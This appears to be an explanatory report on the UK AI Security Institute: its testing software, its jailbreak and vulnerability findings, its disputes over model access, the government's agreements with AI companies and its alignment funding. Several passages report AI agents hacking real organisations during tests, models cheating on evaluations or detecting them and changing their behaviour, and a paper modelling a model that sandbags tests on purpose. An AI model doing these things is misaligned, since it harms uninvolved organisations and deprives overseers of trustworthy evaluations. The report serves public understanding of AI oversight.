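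In a common type of cyber-security exercise, testers build a small practice network with known weaknesses and hide a string of characters in it. Inspect runs the network in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent passes if it finds the string. Models often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task and report the share of attempts that succeed. Inspect also logs each message and command, so testers can check afterwards whether the agent solved the problem or found a way round it.

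Several outside groups use Inspect, including METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception. METR adopted it in place of a system it had built itself. AISI set up Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-made tests, with the Vector Institute in Canada and Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit. Researchers elsewhere also contribute tests to the library.

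A developer that doubts a result from one of these public tests can run the test itself and compare scores, which suppliers cannot do with the Home Office's secret deepfake framework. But public tests lose their value if the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, and some of AISI's tests would be dangerous to publish because they deal with weapons or serious cyber-attacks. AISI therefore shares the software and many standard tests but keeps its most sensitive material private.

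Inspect is also the only part of this work that no company or foreign government can take away, but it has little use in pre-release testing without a model to run it on.

### What the tests found in 2025

The most detailed public evidence that testing leads to fixes comes from 2025, when AISI tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both companies then reported the findings, and Whittaker summarises their reports.

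CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken remote control of a user's session and impersonated the user. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous content.

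Both institutes attacked successive versions of the classifiers that protected Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found faults, including universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. Anthropic changed the system's design as well as individual filters, and used the findings to improve its monitoring and incident response.

This is fairly good evidence. The companies had no obvious reason to invent faults in their own products, and the repairs they described are specific. The institutes also kept testing as the safeguards changed, which matters because a repair can fail or leave a similar fault in place. But the companies chose what to disclose, and a count of a dozen vulnerabilities means little unless we know how serious each one was and how many remain. OpenAI's quick fix shows only that it could repair those two faults quickly, and a weakness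 in the way a model was trained may take much longer to fix.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The few hours of expert work now required will deter a casual user but not a hostile state. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system, and protection varied between companies.

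The same tests showed that the models were improving quickly. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber-security tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that AISI rated as needing up to ten years' experience. Models finished hour-long software engineering tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier.

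### The main tests of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, and AISI found it substantially better at cyber-attacks than any model it had assessed before. Within about a week, ministers made the result public in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), which warned business leaders about it and urged them to strengthen their defences. So the test was useful to people outside Anthropic, even though AISI had no say over the model's release.

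Kendall and Jarvis also reported AISI's view that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months, having previously doubled every eight. Doubling every eight months means nearly threefold growth in a year, while doubling every four months means eightfold growth. But the eight-month figure in the December report described the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction. The ministers left that qualification out of their letter, so readers could easily have concluded that AI was improving at this rate at everything, though AISI was probably still measuring cyber tasks.

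On 4 August, the institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5, a later model, had engaged in hacking against real targets, according to an oversight letter to Anthropic from the Office of Representative Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress. AISI called this "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Shortly before, Anthropic had admitted that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests run with the evaluation company Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. Such tests can therefore harm uninvolved people, so testers need to check the sandbox's security as carefully as they check the model.

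Scores can mislead as well. AISI has studied what it calls cheating, in which a model goes outside the task or breaks the testers' rules. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports AISI's concern that cheating may become harder to detect, and more damaging, as models improve. A model that cheats may get credit for a skill it does not have. It is more dangerous for a test to miss a skill or behaviour that the model does have. Rost points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and argues that even full access to a model's internal weights and training logs does not solve this. If Rost is right, AISI could have all the access it wants and still fail to see how a model will behave in ordinary use.

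AISI has been frank about these limits. On 30 November its directors published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said they were highly uncertain. An institute that only wanted to please the developers would not have written this, although it is easier to warn about the whole industry than about one company's product.

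### The access dispute of 2026

The first interruption came on 12 June, when the US government banned foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies and cyber-security staff in allied countries, and Anthropic suspended access to both models. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

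In July the American broadcaster CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed US government approval for the lists of partners that received their restricted models. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. The model had relaxed safeguards, and only approved members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos models, could use it. Anthropic had not previously left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising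 AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

The government replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. In the Commons, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Prime Minister Burnham about Mythos 5.1. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help keep people safer, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reported.

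Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, gave a fuller explanation to the Business and Trade Committee, which was already pressing the institute for a meeting. He wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that Anthropic had made clear at the time of the release that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added in the letter, quoted in the Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that AISI was "in daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the main developers. De Zoete also argued that the institute's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint.

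The letter established that Anthropic had not singled AISI out, but it did not explain why the company had kept the model inside the US. There is no evidence that Anthropic was retaliating for AISI's disclosure about Mythos 5 four weeks earlier, and a company that wanted to punish AISI would not need to exclude every other foreign organisation as well. Anthropic's announcement of the model suggests that the decision was connected to the US government. According to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, on the Greek news site Enikos.gr, the company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible.

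Three weeks later the problem also affected OpenAI. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg, so the story does not rest only on Politico's anonymous sources.

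A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. This is a reasonable aim if a model can find weaknesses in government networks. Australia had provided a recent example the day before, when it disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. But AISI is part of a close ally's government and exists to find such weaknesses, so delaying its access could also delay their discovery.

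The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks before, unless US agencies had already finished testing that model. If they had, the policy would have changed the order of the tests without preventing Britain from testing. But under this policy, if a model goes on sale as soon as the American tests end, Britain can't test it before release.

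According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give AISI early access. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed the report. The next day Narayan announced in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister said the government had spent several weeks working with Washington and the developers to keep the institute's access, including at a meeting of AI companies at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

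Narayan named only Gemini 4 Argon, but the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The speech therefore supports the Telegraph's report in general terms but does not show that either company had resumed sharing, or that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. When asked how secure the access was, the minister said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express.

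| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | US government bars non-US nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| 30 June | US government lifts the ban |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI |
| September | De Zoete writes to the Business and Trade Committee |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5; OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request |
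| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed it |
| 12 October | Narayan confirms that AISI is testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon |

The dispute has since moved into British politics. In a report on 18 November, the committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called for legal powers over access to models. At the end of the month, Burnham discussed AI risks with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and offered companies AISI's help with independent evaluation. 10 Downing Street presented this as a request for cooperation, so access remains voluntary for now.

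### How far Britain can rely on this access

The case for the voluntary system is stronger than it seems after the events of September. AISI tested Mythos 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 before their public release, though it had no power to demand them. Its access has also been deep. The 2025 repairs came from long, close work in which developers showed AISI their internal tools and the reasoning of their safety monitors. Companies are more likely to do that for people they trust. A law could require a company to hand over a model and a set of documents, but the company might then provide only what the law required.

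De Zoete's point about capability jumps also has some merit. If the leading companies reach similar levels at about the same time, AISI can keep track of what the best models can do without access to every one. GPT-6 Astra would have given officials a fair idea of this in early September, even though they had no access to Mythos 5.1. But the argument applies only to capabilities. Each company builds its own safeguards, and AISI's tests found that protection varies between companies, so testing OpenAI's filters cannot show whether Anthropic's will work. That question mattered for Mythos 5.1 because it had relaxed safeguards.

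If AISI misses the period before release, it can still test a model like Claude Opus 5.5 as any customer can, but by then criminals can use the model too, and AISI may not have a helpful-only version or be able to see how the model is monitored. Only approved organisations could use Mythos 5.1, so AISI could not test it as an ordinary customer. The same restriction made the model less dangerous to the British public, at least as long as the approved users kept it secure.

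AISI's access came into doubt three times between June and September. Each time, the decision was up to an American company or the American government, and Britain could only negotiate. The negotiations seem to have worked quickly, but restoring access that AISI had treated as routine took the efforts of ministers and the prime minister. The need for access is also likely to grow. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that as models become more sophisticated, outside evaluators will need more access to help developers find security faults.

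The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but concludes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. Giving AISI timely access to every model would still not guarantee action when assessments differ. There is no public example of a developer releasing a model against AISI's advice, but this offers little reassurance because ministers usually will not say which models AISI has tested.

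British law could fix only part of this. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would address companies that prefer not to cooperate. But it could not make the US government let a model leave the country, and a developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments might launch late in Britain or not at all.

The voluntary arrangement is therefore a good way to learn about frontier models and get faults fixed, but a poor main safeguard against the release of a dangerous model. The government is nevertheless relying on it more. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

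## The UK's general agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI depends on the developers' goodwill, and the government has recorded some of it in written agreements. DSIT signed MoUs with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, and published all three. They contain only a few lines on AISI and cover much more than safety, including plans for chatbots in public services, new laboratories and data centres.

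### The Google DeepMind agreement

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 11 December, is the most detailed of the three. Liz Kendall signed it for the government and Demis Hassabis signed it for Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company. The legal party, however, is Google LLC in California.

Google DeepMind and Google Cloud promised to explore offering government departments "Gemini for Government", named after Google's family of AI models. Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. It may also lend engineers to departments and to the Incubator for AI, a government team that builds AI software.

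UK researchers get priority access to Google DeepMind's latest specialist scientific models, such as AlphaGenome for studying DNA and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. The company and the government will also support automated laboratories in the UK and look for scientific data worth preparing for AI, for example on fusion energy. According to Computer Weekly's *Google DeepMind partners with UK government to deliver AI*, the company planned to open its first such laboratory in 2026, mainly to develop superconductors, which carry electricity with no resistance.

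The part on security matters most to AISI. In it, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access" to frontier models, do joint research with it, and share more technical information, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. The company will also explore with the government how AI could find and fix cyber threats on a large scale.

Neither side defined "priority technical access". It could mean access before release, deeper access than customers get, or access ahead of other outside testers. The agreement sets no minimum number of days, so Google could comply by giving AISI a new model for one afternoon. It also creates no duty to act on AISI's findings.

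The agreement runs for 36 months, until about December 2028. It is voluntary, is not legally binding and creates no financial commitments. The two sides may not process personal data between them without a separate data-sharing agreement. Since the break-up of DSIT, no single department has been responsible for the whole MoU.

### How the other agreements compare

DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) came ten months earlier, is about a page long, and set the pattern for the later agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) has more on data centres and on uses across government, including justice and defence.

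DSIT published two more agreements on 8 June 2026. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026) is with a company that makes synthetic voices. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026) is with a large maker of networking equipment and is mostly about training and jobs.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | ElevenLabs | Cisco |
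|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | February 2025 | July 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months | Not stated | 48 months |
| Public services | AI tools to help people find government information | Possible uses across government | Possible "Gemini for Government"; a curriculum-based Gemini | Voice tools for disabled people and speakers of other languages | Possible healthcare pilots in Barnsley |
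| Science, skills and investment | Help for science and start-ups; AI supply chain | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas set aside for data centres | Automated laboratories; scientific models | Continued investment in its UK business | Training, work placements, volunteering |
| What AISI gets | Continued joint research | Possible information sharing and joint research | Priority access to models; joint research; information exchange | Studies of how people respond to AI voices | Nothing |
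| Future purchases | No effect | No effect | No advantage or disadvantage | No effect | No effect |
| Checks on progress | None | None | None | None | Quarterly reviews of the Barnsley work; joint progress reports |

DSIT has also signed MoUs with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the Canadian developer Cohere, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Meta instead gave $1 million for a group of "AI fellows", organised with the Alan Turing Institute, who spend a year building open-source tools for public services (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services*).

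Only Google DeepMind promised AISI access to models. Anthropic agreed to continue a research collaboration, and OpenAI qualified nearly everything it offered AISI with the word "may". So Anthropic did not break any promise in its MoU when it released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to AISI.

The Cisco agreement shows that DSIT can write a more specific MoU. Cisco plans at least 60 work placements for university students over four years and up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering. A joint committee with Barnsley Council reviews the local work every quarter, and each side appoints a liaison officer. None of this is binding either, but outsiders will be able to tell whether Cisco did what it planned.

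DSIT could have asked for something similar on safety. For example, Google DeepMind and AISI could report each year how many models AISI received and how many days it had with each before release. These figures would reveal no vulnerabilities and, if published after the models were released, few commercial secrets.

In March 2026 an MP asked whether the government had agreed specific, measurable deliverables with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan, the minister who answered, named none but gave examples of work under way. Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. Narayan also cited vulnerabilities that both companies had fixed with AISI's help. Those fixes are weak evidence of what the MoUs achieved, because AISI was already working with both companies when they signed. Narayan gave no example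 specific to Google DeepMind.

### The separate research agreement

AISI and Google DeepMind announced a second MoU, on research, on the same day as the general one. AISI had been testing the company's models since November 2023, and the two now planned to study broader questions together. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* lists shared access to data and ideas, joint publications and dedicated work between the two teams.

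One of the first subjects is how to monitor a model's chain of thought. If this written reasoning includes a plan to deceive the user, a person or another program could spot the plan and stop it. AISI, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already collaborated on a paper that called this method a "fragile opportunity".

The other subject on AISI's list is AI's effect on the economy. According to the company's account, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), researchers will simulate real work tasks, which experts will check and score. The researchers will then sort the tasks by features such as complexity. This may help to predict how AI will change the labour market.

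Isaac and Larter add a third subject, which they call "socioaffective misalignment", where a model follows its instructions correctly but still acts against a person's wellbeing. An example might be a companion chatbot that keeps a lonely user talking all night. Isaac and Larter also say that Google DeepMind will share its own models, while AISI mentions only data and ideas.

The text of the research MoU does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to it, who owns the results, or whether Google DeepMind can delay a paper it dislikes. The terms on ownership and publication matter more for the economic research than for the work on monitoring, because Google sells the products whose effects on jobs AISI wants to measure, while any developer could use a better way to read a model's reasoning. Joint research also makes AISI a co-author with a company whose models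 it tests.

### Safety, sales and investment in one document

Each of these MoUs covered both the government's testing of the company and its business with the company, and placed them under the same secretary of state. A tester would normally want to keep well away from its employer's business with the company it is testing. The July 2026 reorganisation did not separate the two, because AISI and the officials who promote AI in public services both moved to the Cabinet Office.

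If AISI found a serious fault in Gemini while colleagues were negotiating a "Gemini for Government" deal, a critical report would embarrass those colleagues and might make Google less willing to lend engineers. AISI's managers would see the problem without anyone having to threaten them. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* described the same risk for OpenAI, whose tools could become so useful that governments favour the company in policy decisions.

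The pressure can also work in AISI's favour. AISI has no legal powers, so it may benefit from belonging to a government that companies want to please. If Google refused to let AISI test a model, for example, it would annoy a government that is a possible customer and is helping it to open laboratories.

But the government agreed that the MoU would neither help nor harm Google in competitions for government work, so officials can't openly use contracts to reward the company for sharing a model or punish it for refusing. They can still offer or withhold other things, such as ministers' time and help with scientific data.

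Anthropic was building the GOV.UK assistant when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so its business with the government was not enough to get AISI access to the model. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do on its own, because the decision seems to have been connected to the US government. A few weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed hacking by Mythos 5 agents, which shows that it was willing to publish an awkward finding about an important government partner.

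AISI has also helped to test GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that the government wanted to launch to answer questions about its services. The chatbot runs on Anthropic's Claude models. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, AISI helped to check whether users could talk it into breaking its rules. The testers found it resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. The finding seems fair, although AISI had reasons to want both DSIT and Anthropic to be happy with it.

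Investment raises the stakes further. Google DeepMind promised in its MoU to support the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement between the two governments on AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal. By October 2026, talks on the deal had restarted but were stuck on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. A disagreement over model testing could therefore become part of a trade dispute, though there is no public sign that either government has used AISI in this way.

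The government could reduce these pressures by setting out AISI's access in a separate agreement that has its own duration and doesn't mention sales. AISI already has a separate research MoU with Google DeepMind, although it calls that MoU part of the broader partnership.

### Does the promise on procurement work?

The Google DeepMind MoU has the fullest wording on procurement. It rules out any advantage or disadvantage for the company and its affiliates. DSIT also said it intended to follow the law in future purchases, and neither side intends to do anything that could create an organisational conflict of interest in those purchases. The Anthropic and OpenAI agreements have only one oddly worded sentence on procurement, "It does not prejudice against future procurement decisions", which presumably means that the agreements have no effect on those decisions.

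An official who follows this wording cannot give Google extra marks for having signed an MoU. Procurement law already forbids such favouritism in the competitions it covers, and a losing bidder would sue under that law because the MoU is not binding. The promise would be most useful where the law does not apply, but nobody can enforce the promise there.

It also can't stop a company from learning what officials want, or keep officials from getting used to its product. Engineers who advise a department can influence what it later asks for, even if they don't see the tender before it is published. Staff who have spent a year writing instructions for one model will know how it behaves and may find a rival model worse at first.

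Anthropic's work on GOV.UK is one example of this. In February 2025 the company and DSIT agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. On 18 August DSIT opened a competition with almost the same aim (DSIT, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, 2025). The winner would develop and pilot an assistant to guide people through major life events, starting with finding work. Bidders had 25 days to apply, and the contract's estimated value was £0.

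In January 2026 DSIT announced that it would work with Anthropic on the assistant. Anthropic called this "one of the first major outcomes" of the work that followed the MoU. That description casts some doubt on the idea that the MoU had no effect on procurement. It does not prove that the competition was unfair, since Anthropic may have made the best bid and companies like to describe their successes as part of a plan. But Anthropic had spent months working with the department on AI in public services before other companies could bid.

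Not paying for the pilot also creates problems. DSIT classed the competition as below the threshold for the full procurement rules, so the duty to prepare a conflicts assessment would not normally apply. Yet techUK's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025) described a year of unpaid work with a "clear pathway to production deployment", and acknowledged that the lack of pay would limit who could take part. DSIT had marked the competition as suitable for small firms and charities, but few of them could afford to work unpaid for a year.

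In *'Pro bono' or 'land and expand'?*, Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised an earlier free contract at the Ministry of Justice. The ministry chose a consultancy in eight days without advertising the work under the procurement rules. "Land and expand" is a sales strategy in which a supplier starts with a small or free job and sells the customer more later. DSIT did better than the ministry because it advertised the work and let anyone bid, but the strategy would work just as well after an open competition.

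The government has already switched suppliers once, which is the best evidence against lock-in. Early versions of GOV.UK Chat used OpenAI's models, but the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds it, later moved to Anthropic's Claude. A minister told the Lords that GDS chooses models on performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). By then the government had signed MoUs with both companies, and OpenAI's MoU did not prevent GDS from replacing its models.

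The chatbot's design makes such a switch fairly easy. When someone asks a question, the software searches about 100,000 GOV.UK pages for relevant passages and gives them to Claude, which writes the answer. GDS holds the pages and has its own test questions with ideal answers, so it can give the same passages to another model and compare the results. It may be harder to leave Amazon, which supplies the hosting, the search system and the main database.

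The new assistant will probably be harder to move to another model. It is meant to remember a person's circumstances and guide them through government processes, so GDS will have to adapt and test far more. Anthropic's engineers are working alongside civil servants so that the government can maintain the system alone. That would make the government less dependent on Anthropic's staff, but not necessarily on Claude.

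OpenAI has also gained government business. In October 2025 it announced an agreement for Ministry of Justice staff to use ChatGPT, and its *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI* linked the company's wider UK plans to the MoU. But the MoU may not explain the agreement. According to DSIT's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, officials were using an OpenAI model before the MoU in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's replies to consultations.

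If the GOV.UK pilot succeeds, a further tender for a national service would be the best test of whether Anthropic's rivals can compete fairly. In 2025 DSIT told suppliers that it might hold one in 2026/27. Rivals will have a reasonable chance if the department publishes what it learned from the pilot and lets them test their models on the same tasks. Otherwise Anthropic will know far more than anyone else about what the government needs.

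### The critics and the government's reply

The OpenAI agreement drew the most criticism. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, called it "very thin on detail" in Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal*. She wanted to know what public data OpenAI could use for training and whether the data would stay in the UK. Martha Dark of Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and rights, said the data would be enormously valuable to OpenAI and accused Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who signed the agreement, of putting "the big tech fox in charge of the henhouse".

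DSIT replied that the partnership gave OpenAI no access to government datasets and that any later purchase would go through the "usual robust processes". The reply is convincing about current access to data, since the MoU does not grant access to any dataset and GDS gave no outside company access to data for developing GOV.UK Chat. Dark could still be right about a later contract, so the quality of those processes matters. The GOV.UK competition showed that the full rules do not always apply.

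Kyle argued more broadly that ministers have to deal with global companies that innovate "on a scale the British state cannot match", according to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*. The BBC also found that Kyle had dined with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in March and April 2025. Technology secretaries routinely hold such meetings, but smaller companies rarely get them. UKAI, a trade body for British AI firms, had already complained that the government's AI plans focused too much on big technology companies.

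When an MP asked in March 2026 how many of the AI agreements were with companies based in the UK, Narayan did not give a number. He said that all the partners had headquarters or a significant office in Britain, and that a new commercial strategy would help smaller British firms sell to government. A London office brings jobs and tax revenue, but the US government can still exercise authority over a company's models, as AISI found in 2026.

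Other critics complain that too little has happened. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that DSIT, in reply to a freedom of information request, said it had run no trials under the OpenAI agreement in the seven months since it was signed. Tarek Nseir, whose AI consultancy Valliance made the request, warned that public trust would suffer if flagship partnerships produced no visible progress. Valliance has an interest in faster AI adoption, but DSIT's answer supports the complaint. The answer covered only DSIT's own trials, so OpenAI's work with the Ministry of Justice does not contradict it.

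## Safety research paid for jointly by government and companies

OpenAI also helps the government pay for safety research. In February 2026 it gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a fund led by AISI for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The government also works with companies and universities in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), which studies AI's effects on national security. Academics bring research methods, students and some independence to both programmes. In return they want money, and often models and computing power that their universities can't afford.

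### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI launched the fund in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included Anthropic, ARIA, Amazon's AWS, the national funder UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, and several philanthropic and venture funds. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million.

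Only some of this money can be traced to a particular backer. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, which its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes as a grant that a charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer. CIFAR committed $1 million, presumably Canadian. Brooks (2026) explains in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that this money pays for four projects at Canadian universities, each with $165,000 for a year and a possible second year.

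The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave no figure for Microsoft's contribution. The government gave no figure for Anthropic's either, but Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources.

| Backer | Contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million | Grant |
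| AWS | Up to £5 million | Cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | No figure announced | Computing resources, according to Transformer |
| Microsoft | No figure announced | Not specified |
| CIFAR | $1 million | Grants, with computing resources on top |
| AISI and the other backers | No separate figures announced | Grants, and venture capital from private investors |

OpenAI's grant is about 21% of the £27 million. If the AWS credits count towards the total, OpenAI and AWS together provided up to 39% of it, not counting any contribution from Anthropic or Microsoft. The government has not said whether the credits count, so nobody outside the fund can work out how much of the £27 million is cash.

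The money went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of £450,000 each. Ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute was telling researchers, in *The Alignment Project*, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Who chooses the projects

The first call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's researchers, acting as "research sponsors", judged the outline proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and spent a few weeks helping the applicants improve them. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the decisions. Keeping the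 sponsors off the panel was sensible, since they might have favoured proposals they had helped to improve.

The companies can also have a say in which projects are funded. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". This means a company can read research plans that its critics or competitors have not yet published. The guidance neither gives any backer a veto over the whole fund nor rules one out. A company can presumably decline to fund a project it dislikes, and the project would then need another backer.

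OpenAI said its grant did not influence the selection and only allowed AISI to fund more projects that had already passed review. This is plausible because full applications were due in mid-October 2025 and AISI planned to decide by 19 November, three months before OpenAI announced its grant. AWS and Anthropic had been backers from the start, so the timing does not rule out that they influenced the selection.

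Some of the fund's advisers have ties to AI developers or to applicants. The UK AI Security Institute says on the fund's website that the expert advisers will guide the project's "direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted at the launch, but the government mentioned only his university post in both of its press releases. Another, Sydney Levine, is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, which the government disclosed.

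Yoshua Bengio, also an adviser, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the 60 grants. When AISI announced the winners, it described LawZero's project at length and named Bengio as LawZero's founder, but did not mention that he also advises the fund. There is no evidence that Bengio had any part in the decision, and LawZero's plan for an AI system that is safe by design is well within the fund's scope. AISI told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It should have explained how it did so for LawZero's application.

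### From the call to a published paper

AISI asked for proposals on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to build systems that don't try. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT proposed using mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules for dealing with people who know things you don't. An auction is a familiar example, because the seller doesn't know how much each bidder is willing to pay.

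*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) was published seven months after AISI announced the grant. It presents a preliminary version of the results and names the grant that paid for them. The paper treats an AI model as an agent whose aims and abilities are both unknown. The model can hide an ability, for example by failing a test on purpose (sandbagging), but it can't fake one it lacks.

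In the simplest case, the right action is a number θ, and the model may have better information about θ than the human. If the model takes action a, the human's loss is (a − θ)², so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1. The model's objective is instead to hit θ + b, where b is its bias. The human tests the model and then decides which actions to permit.

If more capable models are less biased, the human can give more freedom to models that do well in the test. A badly biased model isn't capable enough to pass, and a capable model gains nothing by hiding its ability. The human therefore does as well as if they had known the model's ability and bias from the start.

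If more capable models are more biased, the human would want to restrict the models that do well on the test. A capable model would then fail on purpose, and the human would learn nothing useful from the test. The best the human can do is give every model the same permissions.

Bergemann and colleagues cite Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that use a model's test results to decide how far to deploy it. In the second case, that practice achieves nothing. But their example is deliberately simple, and it doesn't show which case applies to real models.

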